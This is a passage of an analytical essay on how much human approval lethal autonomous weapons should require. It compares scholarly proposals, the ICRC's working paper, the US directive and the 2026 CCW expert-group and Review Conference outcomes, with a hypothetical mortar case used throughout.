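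They therefore propose if-then rules. The "if" part of each rule covers what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, such as whether it attacks or defends, whether its targets are people, whether civilians are nearby, and whether it loiters, learns or moves in a swarm. The "then" part assigns one of the five levels they adapted from Noel Sharkey's scale. A human chooses the target at levels 1 and 2, approves the system's choice at level 3, can only veto it at level 4, and has no part in targeting after launch at level 5. Levels 1 and 2 apply by default, and a weapon may operate with less human control only if states have agreed on an exception.

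Amoroso and Tamburrini do not say which of their rules depend on dignity. The answers in the last column of the table come from dropping the duty that comes from dignity and keeping the other two duties.

| Weapon or use | Level of control in their model | Without the duty from dignity |
|---|---|---|
| Any use for which states have not agreed an exception | 1 or 2 | Still a cautious default, though states would have less reason to refuse exceptions for reliable weapons |
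| Defence against objects only, such as incoming missiles | Perhaps 4 | No change |
| Targets that humans chose during planning | 3 | No change while facts may alter before the strike, because the operator checks for this |
| People, or vehicles and buildings with people inside, in places such as deserts or the high seas with no civilians | 3 | Could become 4 or 5 if the weapon reliably recognised surrender and injury |
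| Weapons that loiter, learn or swarm | Closer to 1 or 2 | No change while these abilities make the weapon less predictable |
| Search and attack with no human involvement after launch | Not allowed, unless the limits on time and area are extremely tight | Could be allowed wherever the user can foresee the results |

In the mortar case, the absence of civilians points to level 3, while the loitering points to level 1 or 2. All three levels require a human to choose or approve each strike.

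The law supports human approval, even without an appeal to dignity, as long as machines are bad at recognising whether anybody is wounded or surrendering. Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer level 3 to level 4 for this legal reason, even for attacks on people in a desert, because an operator can check. Dignity starts to matter once a weapon is reliable and its user can foresee what it will do. In the mortar case, the munitions make no mistakes and the commander could not plead ignorance, so law and responsibility would let her approve the target class and do nothing more. Only the duty based on dignity might require an operator to approve each strike.

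Dignity may also affect where drafters draw the line between people and objects. Amoroso and Tamburrini group a crewed tank with soldiers on foot, whereas the ICRC groups it with radars because a tank's legal status is stable. If the wrong is that software determines who dies, Amoroso and Tamburrini's grouping makes more sense.

However, dignity does not explain why the level for such targets should be 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini base the duty on Sparrow's argument that nobody decides whether the target should live or die, which Sparrow himself questions. They infer that we must be able to trace life-and-death decisions to human intentions. But we can trace the mortar crews' deaths to the intentions of a commander who approved the target class.

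Amoroso and Tamburrini's own examples show how hard it is to draw the line. They treat firing several missiles at a particular line of tanks as level 1, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, because a human chose those tanks. They are more doubtful about Brimstone, a British missile that can search a marked area for targets, because the missile then seems to make the choice. In 2007 Britain's air force requested a version that let humans select targets with a laser, because the autonomous one did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still permit level 5 if the time and area were so restricted that the choice of target was reliably traceable to a human. They do not specify how restricted the time and area must be, which a threshold would need to do.

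### Control by limits set beforehand

Wood argues that humans can keep meaningful control of a weapon after launch, even if they cannot contact it, by restricting it beforehand to rule out some of the things that could go wrong. A drone that carries one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Users can set a weapon to switch itself off after an hour. They can also require radar, sound and ground vibrations all to indicate a tank before the weapon strikes, turn off the vibration sensor where soft soil would muffle a tank's movement, and load a list of markings that identify what the weapon must not attack.

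Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the firing loop, in which the weapon applies them. He thinks control requires a human only in the policy loop. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon that can do so, the weapon extends the soldier's will. The soldier must also know the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, so Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

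Wood contrasts such weapons with systems to which people hand over their will. He thinks an officer who defers to a computer's recommendations becomes a cog in a machine, even though the computer cannot fire anything and the officer formally makes every decision. This seriously challenges Amoroso and Tamburrini, whose default includes level 2, at which a program suggests the targets. They could reply that they also require training for operators and explanations of why the program suggested each target. Still, if Wood is right, an officer who picks from a computer's list may have less control than a commander who writes a careful order and cannot change it afterwards.

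Wood's argument works best for target-class approval. "Every armoured vehicle in D-14" names a kind of target, so the soldier can foresee what the weapon will attack. The argument is much weaker for an order to "stop the shelling", because the system has to work out what to attack. The commander therefore hands over part of the decision, much as the deferential officer does. Wood's account thus leads to roughly the same minimum as the laws of war.

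Wood's account is less helpful when it separates controlling a weapon from using it well. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun but exercises it criminally. That may be a reasonable use of the word, but a standard that this person meets protects no one. Most of the protection in Wood's account comes from his further demand that users foresee and limit the results.

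### The missile-defence objection

Wood also argues that requiring human control over each individual attack is a "ban in disguise", because no autonomous weapon could meet the requirement. The link to a ban is not always hidden, since Human Rights Watch said in 2016 that only a ban could guarantee this kind of control. According to Wood, the requirement would also forbid weapons that few people object to, such as guns that shoot down missiles, active protection systems that destroy rockets before they hit a vehicle, and defences against cyberattacks, which may have to react before a human could approve the response.

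Missile defence is a good counterexample to a rule that requires individual approval for every strike, but not to the dignity objection, because an incoming missile has nobody inside it and destroying it on a machine's decision does not wrong anyone. A rule that required individual approval only for strikes on people would not apply to missile defence, and Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules allow for such an exemption.

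It is also unclear how far missile defence conflicts with weaker forms of control. Wood writes that these systems often do not require a human in or on the loop, whereas the ICRC reports that armies have for years used human-supervised versions, whose users can cancel or suspend an attack. Both could be right, because a system that can run unsupervised may still have a supervisor. A rule requiring a human veto might therefore permit most existing missile defences, although a sailor with only seconds to react may not be able to use it well.

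An exemption would have to depend on what a weapon hits, not on whether its purpose is defensive. An automatic air-defence system that shoots down a bomber may kill the bomber's crew, who seem to have as good a claim to a human decision as the mortar crews. This case is harder for a dignity rule than missile defence is, because the rule seems to require a human decision and a fast bomber may leave the defenders little time to make one.

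Wood's other examples are more damaging. He argues that if control had to be direct or close in time, anti-tank mines, fire-and-forget missiles and long-range artillery would be inherently problematic, and he thinks they clearly are not. Limiting the rule to human targets does not answer this objection, because tanks have crews. Nobody approves the individual strike when a SMArt 155 submunition finds a tank. Defenders of individual approval must either condemn such weapons too or explain why limits set beforehand are enough for a tank crew but not for a mortar crew.

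### From control to command

Adam Hepworth and three colleagues would replace the whole standard with "meaningful human command". In *Meaningful Human Command*, they object that control requires a supervisor who can step in, which sacrifices the machine's speed and relies on radio links that an enemy can attack. They base their alternative on mission command, in which officers explain the purpose and limits of an operation and let subordinates decide how to carry it out, and they would allow a subordinate to be a machine.

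Their main example involves no killing. During a battle, a driverless vehicle has to take an unconscious soldier to surgery. It suggests three routes, and the commander chooses one that balances speed against concealment and tells it to report any detour that would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's request for guidance does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the decision after learning of it.

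Most people would be glad that the vehicle kept going. But suppose the commander at the river wants to stop the shelling, and sets the munitions to strike only mortar crews and to request approval before attacking anyone else. They find no mortars, the link fails, and they kill the drivers bringing up the shells because that also helps stop the shelling. Exceeding the vehicle's limit made its journey slightly longer, but the limit on the munitions determined who could be killed, and approving the strikes afterwards would not help the drivers.

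Meaningful human command, if armies used it for lethal attacks, would come close to mission approval, and it fits badly with the arguments from law and responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues would shape a machine's decisions through constraints and preferences rather than try to predict everything it does, but the ICRC thinks users must be able to foresee a weapon's effects well enough to judge whether those effects are lawful. Hepworth and colleagues say that the human commander keeps ultimate authority, but they would secure accountability at the level of the military unit, whereas criminal courts convict individuals. They also concede that machines cannot share the mutual trust that mission command normally depends on. A lieutenant who departs from her orders takes on a duty to judge whether she is right to do so. Asaro would allow the authority to kill to be delegated only to someone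 who can take on that duty, which a munition cannot do.

The philosopher Kate Devitt had used the phrase more cautiously in a 2023 chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*. Devitt's proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they later cannot decide for themselves. Commanders would write an "advance control directive" setting out what a weapon may do when events move too fast for human thought, or so slowly that nobody could stay alert. They would prepare with simulations that slowed down fast systems and sped up slow ones until people could follow and judge the systems' decisions. If something went wrong, investigators could compare what the weapon did with what the directive allowed.

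A detailed directive would be a carefully considered form of target-class approval, and might satisfy law and responsibility better than a hurried approval of each strike. But the medical comparison does not answer the dignity objection, because doctors respect a patient by following a directive she wrote about her own life. The men in the mortar pit have no say in the commander's directive. In writing it, the commander decides in advance and in the abstract that people like them will die, which is what Heyns objected to.

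## Where states, the Red Cross and campaigners put the line

Diplomats and campaigners need wording that covers every weapon, whereas a commander writes a control directive for one weapon in one operation. Most diplomats and campaigners have settled on a phrase about human control or human judgment. For each phrase, we can ask which level of approval it requires and whether the people who proposed it rely on dignity.

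### Attacks and operations

Human Rights Watch comes close to specifying how much human involvement is required. In 2016 it asked for human control over "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". Under that wording, approving a mission would not be enough, and a commander could not count a whole operation as one attack.

She can still say that the operation is the defence of the crossing, which also involves engineers and anti-aircraft guns, and that the search for mortars is a single attack within it. So the wording alone doesn't determine whether she has to make twelve decisions, seven or one. Human Rights Watch's other demand, a ban on autonomous weapons, gives a firmer answer. Under that ban, a human has to approve each strike, or at least choose the particular people the weapon will hit.

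The organisation has appealed to dignity in its reports, including Docherty's of 2014, but its allies don't always do so. The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the UN expert group in March that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. It added that chains of command must always be human, which would exclude the machine subordinates that Hepworth and colleagues have in mind. But a commander who understands her munitions and approves the target class can answer for what they do, so the campaign's argument from accountability doesn't show that a human must approve each target.

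### Rosert and Sauer on putting dignity first

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer think campaigners should rely much more on dignity, and they warn against a society "outsourcing moral costs". According to their paper *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), campaigners won treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 by stressing that these weapons harm civilians indiscriminately, and then made the same case against autonomous weapons.

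Rosert and Sauer agree that machines are bad at recognising civilians, but see two problems with building a campaign on that weakness. Engineers may fix it, and the campaign would then lose its main argument. The argument also implies that nothing is wrong with the weapons if they kill only soldiers. Rosert and Sauer would rather argue that humans must make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield "always and in principle", because a weapon that kills by algorithm reduces its victim to a data point. They expect this to persuade people too, since most of the public reacts to these weapons instinctively rather than from a view about law. A 2018 poll found that 71% of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI.

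Critics complain that dignity has no agreed definition, but Rosert and Sauer reply that "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are ambiguous too, and the laws of war depend on all three. (Crootof defends imprecise standards in a similar way.) This is a good reply to anyone who thinks borderline cases make a principle useless, but it helps less when a principle gives no guidance. The proportionality rule is vague about how much civilian harm is excessive, but a commander knows she has to weigh that harm against the expected military advantage. A commander told only that humans must make the decision doesn't know whether approving a description of a mortar crew counts as making it.

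Rosert and Sauer seem to think it doesn't. They fear that talk of protecting civilians will lead to "mere restrictions", such as allowing autonomous weapons inside marked "kill boxes" or on the high seas. The farmland near the crossing, with its civilians gone, is much like a kill box. So they would presumably forbid the commander to release her munitions there, however carefully she described the target.

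However, they define autonomous weapons by what the weapon does without a human, whatever it strikes. Their best example of an existing autonomous weapon is Harpy, an Israeli munition that attacks radars. A radar has no dignity, although its operators do. If dignity really comes first, we might expect the strictest rule to apply where people are the targets, which is roughly what the Red Cross proposes.

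### "Appropriate" human judgment

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons (January 2023 version, cited by Sari) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase does not specify a level, and the plural suggests that several could be appropriate. A commander exercises some judgment whether she approves a mission, a class of targets or a strike. The directive's stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. This purpose concerns accuracy, not dignity, and a munition that never missed its intended target would satisfy it.

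The UN expert group used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A November 2024 draft would have had states prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that operate without such judgement and control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The phrase was still in the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026). By then, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair had moved it from the part on existing law to the obligations specific to autonomous weapons.

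The move could have mattered a good deal, because a separate obligation of human control could require more than existing law does. If human control only sums up existing law, it requires whatever distinction, proportionality and precautions require. For a reliable munition over empty farmland, that is human approval of the target class. "Context-appropriate" would also be more useful if states had specified which contexts call for which level of control, as Amoroso and Tamburrini do in their if-then rules.

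States adopted the group's final report on 4 September 2026. A week later, the chair described its contents during preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he spoke of a requirement for control and human judgment "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict". The stated reason for human involvement is therefore compliance with law. Neither he nor the American delegate used the term "context-appropriate". The word "meaningful" had been falling out of favour for longer, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event from the same week with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

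Governments that joined the consensus interpreted the requirement in different ways. Italy told the same meeting that people may exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". A commander who writes a target description controls the strikes indirectly, so under Italy's interpretation she might comply without making any further decision. Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods. Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control but did not explain what that requires.

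Turkey went furthest in putting its reading of the text on record. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the group's last day, its delegate said that the text does not preclude autonomous functions "performed within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". Her examples were self-protection and navigation, and few people would object to a munition that navigates autonomously. But an order such as "stop the shelling from this rectangle within two hours" also sets mission parameters, and the statement does not rule out a system choosing its targets within them. Turkey added that the references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

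Even human approval of a mission may not ensure control if the system can change the mission's parameters itself. France listed limits on such changes among the points that experts still have to discuss. If the munitions extended their search into a third hour or into the next valley, they would be carrying out a mission that nobody had approved.

Some delegations were unhappy with the omissions. Austria said a few states had forced important deletions at the last minute. Panama regretted the lack of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on applying human judgment and control. In South Korea, Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) reported that wording on human control and protection had been dropped. The basic requirement remained, so the omissions presumably affected how strong and detailed it is.

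### A formation and a category

The expert group was more exact than most of the philosophers about what it means for people to choose the targets. Its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon refers to a "specific group of targets". The chair recorded on the last day that this means targets determined by the people planning or carrying out an attack, such as a particular formation. He contrasted it with a category or class "within which the system itself determines which objects to identify, select and engage". A weapon that chooses its own targets within a category therefore still counts as autonomous.

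This is nearly the same as the difference between "that man" and "whoever fits the description". The four filmed crews in the orchard would be a specific group, and recently fired mortars with soldiers beside them would be a category. The US directive distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in a similar way.

But a definition only determines which weapons the rules cover, so states could call a weapon autonomous and still allow it to choose targets within a category. The chair also stressed that the definition depends on what a system can do. A munition that can choose targets within a category might therefore count as an autonomous weapon even when its operator approves every strike.

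### The Red Cross proposal

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC proposes two additions to the group's text. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents one or more people. The wording resembles the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, which likewise leaves mines that respond to vehicles outside the ban. The second would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. The group's December 2025 draft included a restriction of this kind, but states later removed it.

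Each rule is incomplete without the other. Under the first alone, a commander who wanted to kill the drivers bringing up shells could specify their lorries as the targets. The second prohibits this, because a lorry is a military objective only while soldiers use it.

The proposal draws its line according to what the weapon targets rather than how much a human approves, but it still implies levels of approval. A weapon that waits for an operator's approval is not autonomous, so an army could still use one against people if an operator approved each strike. For tanks and radars, approving the class of target would be enough, as long as the user could foresee and limit the effects.

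In the working paper, the ICRC gives mostly practical reasons. It repeats its worry about wounded and surrendering soldiers. It adds that armed groups, criminals and police forces might acquire weapons built to target people, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. The paper mentions "ethical concerns" but does not appeal to dignity, although Rosert and Sauer note that the ICRC had drawn attention to dignity in 2018.

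The table applies the main positions to the mortar case. The entries for Human Rights Watch, and for Rosert and Sauer, show the result if the ban they want were adopted.

| Position | What a human must approve before the crews may die | Main reason for human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch in 2016 | Each strike, or the particular crews | Dignity, among other reasons |
| Rosert and Sauer | Each strike, or the particular crews | Dignity |
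| US directive | Whatever is "appropriate" | Avoiding unintended engagements |
| UN expert group's 2026 report | Unsettled, and on Turkey's reading perhaps only the mission | Compliance with the laws of war |
| ICRC | Each strike if the munitions look for soldiers, the target class if they look for mortars | Legal risk, policing and the spread of the weapons |

### Dignity and the crewed tank

In one respect, dignity supports the ICRC's line better than it supports any level of approval. Every version of the dignity objection is about people, so every version explains why shooting down a missile needs less human involvement than shooting a person. Drafters who rely on this distinction need to ask only what the weapon targets, without counting attacks or deciding whether 37 minutes is too long.

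Tanks have crews, and a warship may carry two hundred sailors. Under the ICRC's proposal, a commander could send a weapon to find and sink any enemy warship in a stretch of sea, with nobody approving the strike, but not one to find and shoot a single sentry. If a machine's decision wrongs the people it kills, it is hard to see why it would not also wrong the sailors.

One answer is that the attack on the ship is not aimed at them. Suppose a tank crew hears something overhead, climbs out and runs. A munition that targets tanks will hit the empty tank, not the men, and still achieve the attack's purpose. If the munition targets soldiers, the men remain its target wherever they run. There does seem to be something worse about a weapon that treats a human shape as the thing to destroy.

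Renic and Schwarz object to software that classifies human beings, and a tank detector classifies only vehicles, so their argument favours the ICRC's line. Nagel's principle counts against it, because the principle requires an attacker to direct what she does at her victims as people, and a commander who specifies "any tank" need not have thought about the crew. On that view, taking the soldiers out of the target description makes the order less respectful. The arguments that appeal to mercy and to having a human decide one's own case do not support the exception either, because nobody considers the tank crew or has a chance to spare them.

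The exception would also cover the commander's revised order, which names only the mortars. The ICRC might reply that she would still be using the munitions "in such a manner" that people trigger them, since a mortar that has just fired has a crew beside it, but a tank that has just fired has a crew too.

Drafters could close the gap by extending the ban to any object with people inside or beside it. This would fit the dignity objection better, but it would forbid the SMArt 155 shell and some automatic defences against piloted aircraft. It would also be hard to apply, because a weapon would have to tell a crewed tank from a remotely controlled one. The ICRC's legal reasons explain the exception more easily than dignity does, because a tank is easier to recognise than a soldier's surrender.

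The ban also wouldn't prevent careless approval, because an officer who approves 180 names an hour isn't using an autonomous weapon. It might, however, cover a weapon that searches a building for one man by his face, even though a human chose that man. That would depend on whether the definition excludes weapons whose targets are chosen beforehand.

The proposal still has supporters. In December 2026, *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, called for states to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The reason in its title is much closer to dignity than those in the working paper. Taken literally, it would also rule out autonomous attacks on crewed tanks.

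### The Review Conference of November 2026

By September 2026 more than 70 states supported using the expert group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch agreed that the work was a sufficient basis but said the final report did not reflect all the progress states had made.

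The major military powers were more cautious. At the preparatory meeting that month, Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said that autonomous weapons could have humanitarian advantages. The United States wanted more time to work out how existing law applies, and suggested that states voluntarily share information about their practice. India warned against stigmatising new technology. China and Britain supported a new mandate without asking for a binding treaty. Austria and South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate, and Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. None of these delegations specified a level of approval.

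The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Its president announced that the 128 parties had agreed to launch the "elaboration" of an international instrument over the next two years. He told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (report carried by The New Indian Express). Around 100 countries had backed legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters report *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026). States therefore left open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

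Every decision requires consensus, which gives each government a veto over the wording. A state that wants individual approval for strikes on people will have to persuade Russia, which wants to choose its own forms of control. The easiest phrase to adopt is therefore one that each side can interpret in its own way. The ICRC's proposal leaves less room for interpretation, which may be one reason it did not get into the expert group's report.

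Some observers and former officers think states should consider a process outside the convention. Supporters of the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did so after talks under the convention failed. Rosert and Sauer expected in 2019 that this might happen again, and thought dignity would carry more weight in other forums, such as the UN General Assembly, than in a forum concerned with the laws of war. For now, the talks remain under the convention. The conference president wants states to establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which they allow subject to regulation, so a government that thinks dignity requires more than the law does will have to make that case itself.
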